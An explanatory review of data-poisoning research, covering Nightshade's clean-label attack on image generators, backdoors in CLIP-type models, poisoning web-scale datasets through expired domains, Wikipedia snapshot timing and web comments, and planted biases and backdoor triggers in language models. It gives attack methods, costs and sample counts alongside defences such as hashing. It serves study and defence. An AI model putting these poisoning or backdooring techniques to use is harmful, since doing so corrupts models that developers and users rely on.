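# Nightshade's few-sample poisoning results and the security of AI training data

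## What is data poisoning, and why did very large models seem safe from it?

Shawn Shan is a computer scientist who builds tools for people whose pictures are in AI training data without their consent. He finished his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 2025, and Dartmouth's *Shawn Shan* page lists him as an assistant professor of computer science. In 2023, he and five colleagues at Chicago described Nightshade, a program that alters an image so that an AI image generator trained on it learns something false.

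Nightshade is a form of data poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by placing chosen examples in its training data. An artist runs a picture through the program and posts the altered copy online, where a company's software may later collect it. Once a training set holds enough of these pictures, a model trained on it draws the wrong thing for a particular word, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) needed only about a hundred pictures to do this to models that had learned from hundreds of millions, although the common assumption had been that it would take millions.

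### What Nightshade is for

Nightshade came out of a dispute over consent. Companies train image generators on pictures from the open web, and artists who object can join an opt-out list or use robots.txt, a file that asks automated crawlers to stay away from a website. Shan and colleagues point out that companies can ignore both. Larger companies have promised to respect robots.txt, but smaller ones have no incentive to, and outsiders can't reliably check whether a company complies. Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group, protects an artist's style from someone who retrains a private copy of a model on ten or twenty of that artist's pictures. Nightshade instead targets the base model, so that the damage reaches every user.

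MediaNama (2024) quotes the team as saying that they wanted to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until paying for a licence looks like the better deal, not to break models. In *Meet Nightshade*, a November 2023 interview with Jon Keegan of The Markup, Shan described the problem as a "huge power asymmetry" between individual artists and big companies. He said he could not stop a company from taking an artist's data, but he could make the data harmful to take, and he hoped this would give both sides a reason to work together.

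Shan also told Keegan that companies might learn to filter out the altered images, and that he would count this as a win of sorts, since the artist never wanted the company to train on them. A filter that caught every Nightshade image would therefore give artists what they asked for, and it would also be a working defence for people worried about the security of training data.

Shan was fairly open about the drawbacks. Nightshade does not affect pictures that companies have already collected. Anyone can also use it, and Keegan gave the example of an advertiser who makes a generator produce Teslas whenever somebody types "luxury cars". Shan compared this to digital rights management, which protects copyright but which companies have also misused, and thought the collateral damage was worth accepting. MediaNama reported that the developers also cautioned that the alterations are more visible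 on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds, and that AI companies would probably find ways around the tool in time.

Many artists wanted Nightshade anyway. The app came out on January 18, 2024, according to the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page, and Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads in the first five days. MIT Technology Review's *Shawn Shan* (2024) profile put the total above 700,000. Claire Fu, writing for the university's computer science department when Shan won the magazine's Innovator of the Year award, put it just under a million. These figures measure interest among artists, but they don't show how many altered pictures any company collected or whether any commercial model drew worse pictures as a result.

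### How a generator learns from captions, and how poison gets in

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion learns from pictures paired with captions. The caption is usually the alt text that a web page shows if the picture fails to load. During training, software compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its features, and gradually adds random noise to them. The model learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. After training on enough pairs, it can start from pure noise and a caption that wasn't in its training data, and produce features that a decoder turns into a new picture. In *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, Shan (2025) defines the goal for a picture *x* with caption *s* as making the generator's output G(*s*) match Φ(*x*), the features of the real picture.

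That goal includes no definition of a dog. The model connects the word with certain features because images with those features had captions containing "dog", so whoever supplies the image-caption pairs can shape that connection. Nearly anyone can supply pairs to a web-scale dataset, meaning millions to billions of items that software collects automatically from the internet. LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several well-known generators, lists over five billion image addresses with their alt text, from three billion web pages. Its filters mostly remove short captions and pairs whose image and text do not match.

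A poison sample is a planted training example, either an image with its caption or, for a language model, a text document. The crudest kind is dirty-label poison, where the caption visibly does not match the image. Shan's example for Keegan was a picture of a cat with the alt text "a picture of a dog". With enough of these in the training data, the model starts to associate "dog" with cats, but a person can easily spot the mismatch, as can many automated checks. Clean-label poison, the kind Nightshade makes, is harder to spot. The picture shows a dog and the caption mentions a dog, but someone has shifted the pixels slightly so that the features the model extracts resemble those of a cat.

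A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a classifier, a model that assigns labels to photographs, might work well until someone pastes a small checkerboard into the corner of a photograph. With that trigger present, the model labels the photograph "basketball", whatever it shows. An owner who tests the model on ordinary photographs will see nothing wrong. Nightshade has no trigger in this sense, because it corrupts an everyday word that users type for their own reasons. Users will see the damage as soon as they type that word.

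Poison can also enter at different stages of training. The first stage is pretraining, a long period of training on broad data, which took about 150,000 hours of GPU time and cost about $600,000 for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Post-training is later and shorter, and makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A chatbot, for instance, learns from a vast amount of web text in pretraining and from a much smaller set of example conversations in post-training. Continued training updates an already trained model on newly collected data, as Stability AI did when it built version 1.0 of Stable Diffusion XL on top of version 0.9. It is common because starting over is so expensive, and it gives a poisoner who missed the original data collection another chance. Shan expected companies to keep scraping because a model with no data from after 2023 would become outdated.

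### A percentage or a number?

The amount of poison an attack needs can be measured as a count or as a rate, and most of the disagreement about large models is over which measure is right. The poison count, *p*, is the number of poison samples. The poisoning rate is the share of all the training data that is poison, or *p*/*N*, where *N* is the size of the whole dataset. A hundred poison samples make up 10% of a dataset of a thousand images, but only one in six million images in a dataset of 600 million.

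If an attack works only above some fixed rate *r*, the poisoner needs *r* × *N* samples for a dataset of size *N*, so doubling the dataset doubles the work. Size is then a defence that requires no extra effort, because companies are making their datasets bigger anyway. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of samples, the required rate shrinks as the dataset grows, and growth gives no protection.

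Before Nightshade, most people judged the threat of poisoning by the percentage of training data an attacker would have to corrupt. The earlier figures that Shan and colleagues collect and argue against are above 5% for a backdoor in a classifier, 20% for general damage to a classifier, and 50% for one recent backdoor in a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise. They compare these figures with the size of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million image-text pairs that developers often use to train generators. Poisoning even 1% of that subset would mean corrupting 6 million images.

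| Attack | Rate in earlier work, per Shan and colleagues | Poison samples if the same rate applied to 600 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration only | 1% | 6 million |
| Backdoor in a classifier | above 5% | above 30 million |
| General damage to a classifier | 20% | 120 million |
| Backdoor in a diffusion model | 50% | 300 million |

No single person is going to post 30 million doctored images and get a company to collect them all. A crowd could post millions (24 for each of Nightshade's first 250,000 downloads would make 6 million), but the company would have to collect every one, and the artists would have to agree on which word to attack. So it was reasonable to believe that large generators were safe, provided the percentages carried over to them.

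That proviso is the argument's weak point. Suppose an attack on a dataset of 50,000 images succeeds with 500 poison samples and fails with fewer. The attack might need 1% of the dataset, or it might need 500 samples whatever the dataset's size. With 600 million images, it would need 6 million poison samples in the first case but still only 500 in the second. Only an experiment that varies the size of the dataset can distinguish the two cases.

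The earlier figures also cover attacks with different aims. An attacker who wants to make a classifier worse at everything has to overcome the effect of all the clean data, and would plausibly need to poison a sizeable share of the total. Getting one photograph mislabelled means overcoming far less, so there is no strong reason to expect a single threshold to cover both.

### The evidence from 2021

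Carlini and Terzis, two researchers at Google, had already run the kind of experiment that separates the poisoning rate from the number of poisoned samples. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), they attacked models of the same type as OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from images and captions but does not generate images. CLIP turns every image and caption into a point in a shared space. Training moves each image closer to its own caption and further from other captions. To classify a photograph, a user compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

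They did the same arithmetic and found that, at the rates earlier attacks on classifiers required, a poisoner would have to modify a million images in CLIP's training set, which they called unrealistic. They therefore looked for attacks that needed between 100 and 10,000 times fewer images. The earlier rates they had in mind were lower than the ones in Nightshade, at about 1% on average for clean-label backdoors and 0.1% for attacks on models that learn from partly labelled data. Researchers commonly believed that there was a safe percentage, but they did not agree on what it was.

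In their first attack, they picked a single photograph and a wrong label for it, such as "basketball". They searched the dataset for captions containing that word, paired those captions with copies of the photograph, and added the pairs to the training data. The captions had to vary because, with only one, the model could have met the training goal by moving the caption towards the photograph and leaving the photograph where it was. They trained 32 models to measure how often the attack worked. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in a dataset called Conceptual Captions (0.0001%), the model picked the intended label for the photograph from a thousand possible labels 40% of the time.

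They repeated the attack on a second dataset of 15 million pairs, where 15 poison samples succeeded 20% of the time, and concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. That conclusion seems a little generous, because the attack used five times as many poison samples, which was the same share of the data as before, and succeeded half as often. But the two datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

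The backdoor attack used a checkerboard patch that covered about half a percent of the picture. Carlini and Terzis pasted it onto many photographs and gave them all captions for the target label. When 300 of the 3 million training pairs, or 0.01%, were poisoned this way, the model gave new photographs with the patch the target label about half the time. On ordinary photographs, the poisoned models were not measurably less accurate than clean ones.

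Then they varied the size of the dataset. Training 32 models for every setting would have been too expensive, so they trained eight and used a steadier measure. They measured how much adding the patch to two photographs increased the similarity the model computed between them. With 300 poison samples, they tried datasets from 50,000 pairs up to 3 million. The poisoning rate fell sixtyfold, from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the backdoor stayed about as strong. With only 75 poison samples, the backdoor held up until the dataset reached a million pairs and weakened at two and three million.

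A fixed rate cannot explain the first of those results. A fixed count explains it better, but the second result suggests that the necessary count may grow with the size of the dataset, though perhaps much more slowly. They also found that larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it reliably.

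Other researchers extended the method, and *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) credits it with laying the groundwork for attacks with optimised triggers and for attacks on models that several parties train together. Nightshade doesn't cite the 2021 paper, though it cites later attacks on similar models. It calls its own result surprising, which is fair for image generators, but for models that learn from captioned images in general, the safe percentage was already in doubt two years earlier.

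Still, the 2021 numbers do not transfer directly to a generator. The largest dataset had 15 million pairs, one fortieth of LAION-Aesthetic, and the test of scale went no higher than 3 million. The three-sample attack was also unusually easy, because the model only had to memorise the photograph it was later tested on. The backdoor relied on a patch that almost never occurs in ordinary pictures, so hardly anything in the clean data contradicted it. An attack meant to make a generator fail on the word "dog" would face much more contradicting data. Shan and colleagues found the word in about 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions, or some 600,000 pairs, and nearly all of them reinforce the correct meaning.

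## How can about a hundred images corrupt a concept in an image generator?

Shan and colleagues argue that about a hundred images could corrupt a concept such as "dog", even though 600,000 captions use the word correctly, because a poisoner only has to overcome the clean images for that word and can ignore the other 599 million. By "concept" they mean any word for an object or style that a user might put in a prompt. They use "concept sparsity" for the small share of a large dataset that relates to any one concept.

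### How sparse is a concept?

The Nightshade paper measured how rarely individual concepts appear in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million images. The captions contain 22,833 different valid English words, and the paper treated every noun as a concept. More than 92% of concepts each appear in less than 0.04% of captions, or fewer than 240,000 images. Words that are popular in prompts also tend to be rare in the captions. Of ten words that people often use in prompts for the generator Midjourney, six appeared in 0.04% of captions or less. "Fantasy" appeared in 0.040% and "dragon" in 0.049%.

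Word frequency misses some of the relevant data, since a picture captioned "puppy" also teaches a model about dogs. Semantic frequency therefore adds the pairs whose captions contain related words. Shan and colleagues used CLIP to turn each word into a point and counted two words as related if their points were less than 4.8 apart, a cutoff they took from the distances between synonyms. By this measure, "fantasy" rises to 0.047% and "dragon" to 0.104%, while "neon" rises from 0.024% to 0.93%. More than 92% of concepts remain below 0.2%.

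Words that people actually type have far more samples than the paper's abstract suggests. Its figure for one concept, generally "on the order of thousands", may be right for rare nouns, but "fantasy" has about 282,000 related pairs, and even "alien", the rarest of the ten, has about 72,000. Each of these concepts is a small share of the dataset, but its pairs would still heavily outnumber a hundred poisoned images.

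### A first test with mislabelled pictures

Shan and colleagues began with dirty-label poison. To attack "dog", they paired pictures of cats with captions that mentioned dogs but not cats. Here "cat" was the destination concept, which the model should draw instead of a dog. They did this for 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles).

The Nightshade paper reports tests of the attack in two settings. In the first, a model was trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, which included an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept. In the second, three pretrained models (Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) were trained further on 100,000 new pairs. These models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images.

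The attack success rate is the share of test outputs that show the behaviour the poisoner wanted. For Nightshade, a CLIP classifier labelled the generated images, and any label other than the correct concept counted as a success, even if the image did not show the concept the poisoner was aiming for. Unpoisoned models produced such errors less than 8% of the time. In a separate check, 185 people rated how well images matched their prompts, and their ratings generally gave higher success rates than the classifier did.

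According to the classifier, the model trained from scratch drew the wrong thing 77% of the time with 500 poison samples and 92% of the time with 1,000. The finished models needed about 750 samples to reach 85% and 1,000 to pass 90%. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style covers the whole picture. In a test on 15 objects, sparser concepts were easier to corrupt, and semantic frequency predicted the difference better than word frequency did.

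*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the idea that poisoning takes fewer images when it is tied to one word. The researchers trained generators on pictures with a hidden logo. When they put the logo only on pictures captioned with words like "backpack", poisoning 5% of the training set made the logo appear in 48.5% of test images. Without tying it to a word, they had to poison every image to reach 45%.

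Still, 500 samples against 2,260 clean ones is a heavy dose, more than one for every five.

### How Nightshade gets more out of each image

Nightshade reduces the number of poison samples needed by making their effects on the model consistent. Ordinary training pictures of dogs vary in breed, pose, background and caption, so each one changes the model's parameters in a slightly different direction. Many of these changes partly cancel out, and the model learns the concept slowly. Poison samples that all change the parameters in the same direction can therefore have far more influence than the same number of ordinary images.

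To get this agreement, Nightshade starts with captions that are mainly about the target word. It ranks the captions in a large collection by how close their CLIP-style text features are to those of the word, keeps the top 5,000, and picks from those at random so that a defender cannot easily reproduce the choice. All the samples share one destination concept, such as "cat". Nightshade then repeatedly prompts a generator with "a photo of a cat" to produce a set of typical cat images, called anchor images.

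Pairing these cats with dog captions would still be dirty-label poison, which is easy to spot, so Nightshade replaces each cat with a real photograph of a dog that has nearly the same features as the cat. It looks for a small change to the photograph that brings its features as close as possible to the anchor's, with a penalty if the change becomes too visible:

minimise over δ:  ‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*a*)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − *b*, 0)

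Here *x* is the dog photograph, *a* is the anchor image of a cat, δ is the change to the pixels, and Φ gives a picture's features. The first term shrinks as the altered dog's features approach the cat's. In the second term, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. This term is zero until the change exceeds the budget *b*, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.07, and then it grows with the excess. The number α sets how heavily the excess counts. Altering one image took 94 seconds on average on a single graphics card.

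The alteration alone does not explain Nightshade's strength. Glaze, an earlier tool by Shan and colleagues, also shifts an image's features, but when they built poison with its method, they needed about 800 samples, hardly fewer than with plain mislabelling.

### What a hundred samples did

Nightshade's attack success rate was 70–80% with 50 poison samples and above 84% on all four models with 200. On Stable Diffusion XL, it was 85% with 100 samples. These are strong results, but the abstract's claim that fewer than 100 samples can "completely control" a prompt's output goes further. Image quality also fell among the pictures that still counted as correct, including one of a dog with six legs. Participants in the user study considered only 40% of these pictures usable after 25 poison samples and 20% after 50.

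A poisoner usually won't know which model a company is training, so Shan and colleagues also made poisoned images with one model and tested them on another. With 200 samples, success ranged from 72% to 90%. Images made with Stable Diffusion XL transferred best. More elaborate prompts, such as a dog in the Amazon rainforest or a blue dog, made little difference, with success rates of 89–91%.

The damage spreads to related concepts, so users cannot easily avoid it by choosing another word. After 100 poison samples targeted one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, the concepts closest to it in CLIP's text space failed 76% of the time, and those at a distance of 3 to 6 failed 69% of the time. The rate fell to 22% at distances of 6 to 9. Beyond 9 it was 5%, which is within the error rate of a clean model. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025)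 attributes this spread to the structure that related words share in the model's internal space.

The damage can also spread between associated words whose text embeddings are far apart. A model poisoned on "fantasy art" failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, but could still produce Van Gogh's style. Across 195 artists, 200 poison samples aimed at an artist's style made prompts with only the artist's name fail more than 91% of the time. Separate attacks can also combine. After one attack turned dogs into cats and another turned fantasy art into impressionism, a prompt for a dog in a fantasy art style produced an impressionist cat.

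Outside tests of Nightshade have had mixed results. Jang and colleagues reported that when they used a single cat picture as the target, the model reproduced that picture whatever the prompt, so a user who asked for a dog playing in a pool would get the same cat and no pool. When they used varied target pictures, the effect faded or image quality dropped. This counts against the original claim, because the varied case is closer to Nightshade's method, which uses a different anchor for each poison sample. But they illustrate these results with example pictures and give no success rates.

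*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported better results from Nightshade. With 50 poisoned concepts, their version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the intended wrong object about 82% of the time, a stricter test than counting any wrong picture. However, their attackers retrained the model themselves, which is much easier than posting images online and hoping a company collects them.

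### Would a hundred be enough in a full training run?

Shan and colleagues also added more clean images related to a concept to the training data of their from-scratch model, and measured how many poison samples they needed for a success rate above 90%. The number of poison samples needed rose linearly with the number of related clean images, at about 2% of them on average.

Two percent of the original 2,260 related images is about 45 poison samples. That seems slightly low, since 50 samples gave only 70–80% in the main tests, but it is the right order of magnitude. The same rule gives much larger numbers for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic. The figures below are extrapolations, because the experiment used only about a million pairs and nobody in these studies trained a poisoned generator from scratch on 600 million.

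| Concept | Semantic frequency | Related pairs among 600 million | Poison samples at 2% (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | about 5,600 |
| dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| neon | 0.93% | 5.6 million | about 112,000 |
| portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

A hundred images would probably not be enough to corrupt "fantasy" in a full training run. About 5,600 might be, which is still only 0.001% of the dataset, far below the 5% or 20% that earlier work suggested. A group of artists could produce that many, but they would have to agree on the word to corrupt and preferably on the concept to replace it with, since much of Nightshade's strength comes from consistency. Even a large campaign would struggle to corrupt "portrait".

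The 2% rule also gives an answer to whether the rate or the count matters, at least for this attack. The poisoner needs a certain share of the concept's data. If a company doubles its dataset and keeps the same mix of subjects, the related clean images double, and so does the number of poison samples needed. A larger dataset is therefore still a defence, only a far weaker one than people had assumed. If the company adds pictures of unrelated subjects instead, the number should hardly change. (Experiments on language models have since found a count that stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.)

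### Why an update is easier to poison

About a hundred samples were enough to poison a concept in large models because the poison was added during continued training. If the 2% rule applied to all the data those models had ever been trained on, poisoning a concept with 986,000 related images would take nearly 20,000 samples. It took one or two hundred because the earlier images, which had shaped the models' starting parameters, were not in the new training data and so could not offset the poison.

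If about 986,000 of 600 million images relate to an average concept, a model update using 100,000 random images would include around 160 of them. A hundred poison samples would then be, by a rough estimate, nearly 40% of the update's images for that concept. The share could be higher, because the Nightshade paper's main text gives the update size as 100,000 images, but an appendix gives 50,000.

Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion V2 with 500 samples, then trained it on another 200,000 clean images. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time, even though, by the same estimate, over 300 of the clean images were related to the concept.

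Continued training is common, so this is a realistic weakness. But the experiment tests a model that has already learned from hundreds of millions of images and is now learning from a small new batch, so it does not show whether a hundred poisoned images scattered through the original training set would have had any effect.

### When the whole model breaks down

Shan and colleagues also poisoned many unrelated concepts at once, with 100 samples for each. At 250 concepts, Stable Diffusion XL became noticeably worse at everything, including prompts they hadn't attacked, such as "a person". At 500 to 1,000, its pictures looked like random noise. The researchers measured the decline with an alignment score, which is higher when pictures match their prompts better. A model that outputs pure noise scores 0.20.

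| Poisoned concepts | Poison samples | Stable Diffusion XL, updated on 100,000 clean pairs: poisoning rate | Alignment score | Model trained from scratch on 1 million clean pairs: poisoning rate | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 1% | 0.29 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 2% | 0.27 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 5% | 0.24 |

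Poisoning 250 concepts is no longer a few-sample attack, because it takes 25,000 poison images beside 100,000 clean ones. That is 20% of the data, or a third if the update contained only 50,000 clean images. Earlier work gave the same 20% rate for general damage to a classifier. The model trained from scratch fell to the same score of 0.24 at a lower rate, about 5%. At that rate, a dataset of 600 million images would need about 30 million poison images. The real number could be lower, since ten times as much clean data required only twice as much poison here, but the two models differ in too many ways to establish a trend.

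Shan and colleagues suspected that so many mismatched pairs made it harder for the model to learn how words and images correspond, but left the explanation to later work. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) focused on cross-attention, the part of a generator that connects words in a prompt with regions of the picture. Ding and Shan worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check of the first. In a healthy model, a map of these connections for "bird" shows the outline of a bird, but in a collapsed model the maps show scattered noise, even for words that nobody poisoned.

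They described training as matching a map of captions to a map of images, and defined a measure called alignment difficulty. Most of it (80% in their main experiments) is the average distance between each image and its own caption. The rest measures how often images close together have captions far apart, or the reverse. Poisoning one concept in a large dataset hardly changes the alignment difficulty, so the model can learn the false meaning as easily as it learned the true one. That explains why a model with a poisoned "dog" can still draw cats correctly.

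Ding and colleagues proved that the matching can get harder as more concepts are poisoned, provided that clean examples of different concepts are well separated and the poison is arranged in a particular way. They conjecture that the model collapses because, beyond some level of difficulty, it can no longer fit all the contradictory pairs and learns a blend of them that looks like nothing in particular. They could not say where that level lies.

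Their experiments fit this account fairly well. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poison samples per concept, so poisoning 100, 250 and 500 concepts made 8%, 20% and 40% of the data poison. With clean-label poison, the share of pictures that both matched the prompt and looked good fell from 88% to 66%, 55% and 47%, respectively. With mislabelled pictures, it fell to 58%, 42% and 36%. When they trained a model on CIFAR10, which has only ten kinds of object, poisoning most of the kinds did not degrade the rest, which makes sense if a model can still learn such a small set of contradictions.

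But alignment difficulty does not predict the damage across different kinds of poison. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts raised it from 0.441 to 0.465, and mislabelled pictures in 100 concepts raised it to 0.470, yet the clean-label model was worse. This is probably because the measure was calculated with CLIP, whose features Nightshade's alterations barely affect. The damage also depends on the generator. With 100 concepts poisoned by mislabelled pictures, the share of good pictures fell to 58% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but to 18% in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where many outputs were a single block of colour.

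Wang and colleagues build on this analysis and describe the collapse as a conflict between learned associations that share the same internal space. One word may become tied to several incompatible images, or the picture regions that the model connects with different words may start to overlap. When they tested Nightshade on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 poisoned concepts, the model drew the intended wrong objects 87–91% of the time, and its accuracy on clean prompts fell from at least 96% to 57–59%. However, a standard measure of image quality got only slightly worse, so the model still drew many clear pictures instead of collapsing into noise, though they often showed the wrong thing.

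## Can poisoned data get into a real training set and survive cleaning?

In the Nightshade experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves, whereas artists can only post their pictures and hope that a company collects them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get data into a training set more reliably. Earlier researchers had assumed, in hundreds of papers, that an attacker could change the training data. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to get chosen material into a public dataset, and they measured both without poisoning anyone's data.

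### Pictures that change after the index comes out

LAION-400M, a public dataset of 408 million image-caption pairs, is, like LAION-5B, an index of web addresses and captions. Distributing the pictures would take a lot of storage and raise privacy and copyright problems, so anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download them separately. But a picture can change after the index is published, so someone who downloads it two years later may get something the dataset's maintainers never saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

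When a web domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and control the images it hosts. Expired domains had hosted 0.71% of LAION-400M's images. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of the dataset cost no more than $60 a year, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05%. New datasets have the same problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

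This matters mainly if people still download the old datasets, so Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, returned an error instead of a picture, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also put a robots.txt file on the domains to keep ordinary crawlers away, but noted that dataset crawlers ignore it, which supports the artists' complaint about that file.

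To test the attack, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a particular photograph in 60% of attempts. A similar attack made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. As in the 2021 experiments by Carlini and Terzis, the model only had to memorise a photograph. The result shows that the attack can work on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs, even when the attacker can't control the captions. The poisoning rate was a little higher than the 0.0001% used in 2021, so we can't conclude that a fixed number of poisoned images is enough at any scale.

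### What would $60 do to a generator?

Figures from the Nightshade paper and from Carlini and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many concepts an attacker could corrupt this way, though neither paper gives one. In LAION-400M, the 0.01% that $60 would buy is about 40,800 images. A concept with a 0.1% share, such as "dog", has about 408,000 related pairs. If poison samples equal to 2% of a concept's related pairs are enough at that size, as they were in the Nightshade experiments, corrupting "dog" would take about 8,200 samples, so $60 would cover about five such concepts.

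The estimate again extrapolates that relation far beyond the million or so pairs it is based on, and it assumes that every poisoned image passes the company's filters. The captions are a bigger problem, because someone who buys a domain can replace its pictures but not their captions, which are fixed in the index. If the captions on those domains were typical of the dataset, only about 41 of the 40,800 would concern dogs. Even all the expired domains together would have only about 2,900 dog captions, well short of 8,200. With the original captions, spending $60 on domains would probably not corrupt "dog", although it might corrupt a subject concentrated on a few abandoned websites.

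Many companies now replace the original captions with new ones written by a model. The new caption is then based on the replacement picture, so an attacker could use all 40,800 images on any concepts they chose. This makes five concepts a reasonable guess again. Preparing the images would take longer than buying the domains, because Nightshade takes 94 seconds per image, or about 44 days for all of them on one graphics card.

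### Edits just before a snapshot

The second route, frontrunning, works on sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit at a random time would rarely end up in a dataset. But dataset builders use Wikipedia's regular snapshots instead of the live site, and a snapshot keeps a bad edit even if someone removes it a minute later. The snapshot process is consistent enough that an outsider can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

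Carlini and colleagues combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors had reverted past edits. They estimated that an attacker who tried every article once could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits to test these estimates, and they acknowledge that bans and edit limits would probably keep a real attacker well below them. But an attacker targeting only a few articles could try each one repeatedly.

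### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If the file changes at all, so does the code. A dataset's maintainers publish a hash for each picture, and the downloader discards any picture that no longer matches. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added hash checking as an option in the most popular download tool.

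A strict hash check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 version of Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had matching hashes. The check would therefore discard about 60% of the images still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

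Adoption of hashes has been patchy. Carlini and colleagues later added three datasets released after the first version of their paper, and none had hashes. Hashes also don't protect against ordinary use of Nightshade. If an artist posts an altered picture before the maintainers build their index, the hash will match the altered version.

To counter frontrunning, Wikipedia could snapshot its articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold back each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. A day's delay would let editors catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. The data would be slightly older, moderators would have more work, and articles that few people watch would remain exposed.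 Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report a change to the snapshots.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public collection for training language models. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, an archive of ordinary web pages that has no central team of editors to catch malicious changes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted in the public comment sections of those pages would end up in a training set. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with poisoned text, then ran the copies through the software that prepares Dolma 3.

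The estimate has three stages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they examined. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text from the page. Only 5.5% of the pages that got this far then passed the filters for spam-like features, language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

A poisoning attempt on a random page has a 0.13% chance of succeeding. Although that chance is small, 0.13% of Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. At that success rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in one set of language-model experiments.

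The first stage is uncertain in both directions. It counts any page with comments, though in a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. But an attacker would skip pages without comments, so they would need to post far fewer than 190,000 comments. The last stage depends on one dataset's filters, and other filters may be stricter. Revising the comments with GPT-4.1 over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival, which suggests that filtering depends mostly on the page around the comment.

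Adverts did not provide another way in, although anyone can pay to place one on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. A browser normally loads adverts after the page, and Common Crawl saves the page before they load. Even when the researchers used a crawler that loaded the adverts, most were in separate frames that kept their contents out of the page's text, and none of the text that did appear came from an advertiser.

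Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and found that it removed some kinds of poison far better than others. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger phrase for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%. However, a plain claim that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. A good paraphrase keeps the original meaning, so it will also keep a false claim that reads naturally.

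To test whether such claims affect a model, they trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured, for example, Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave the favoured answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size when poison made up 0.1% of the training text.

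| Parameters | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

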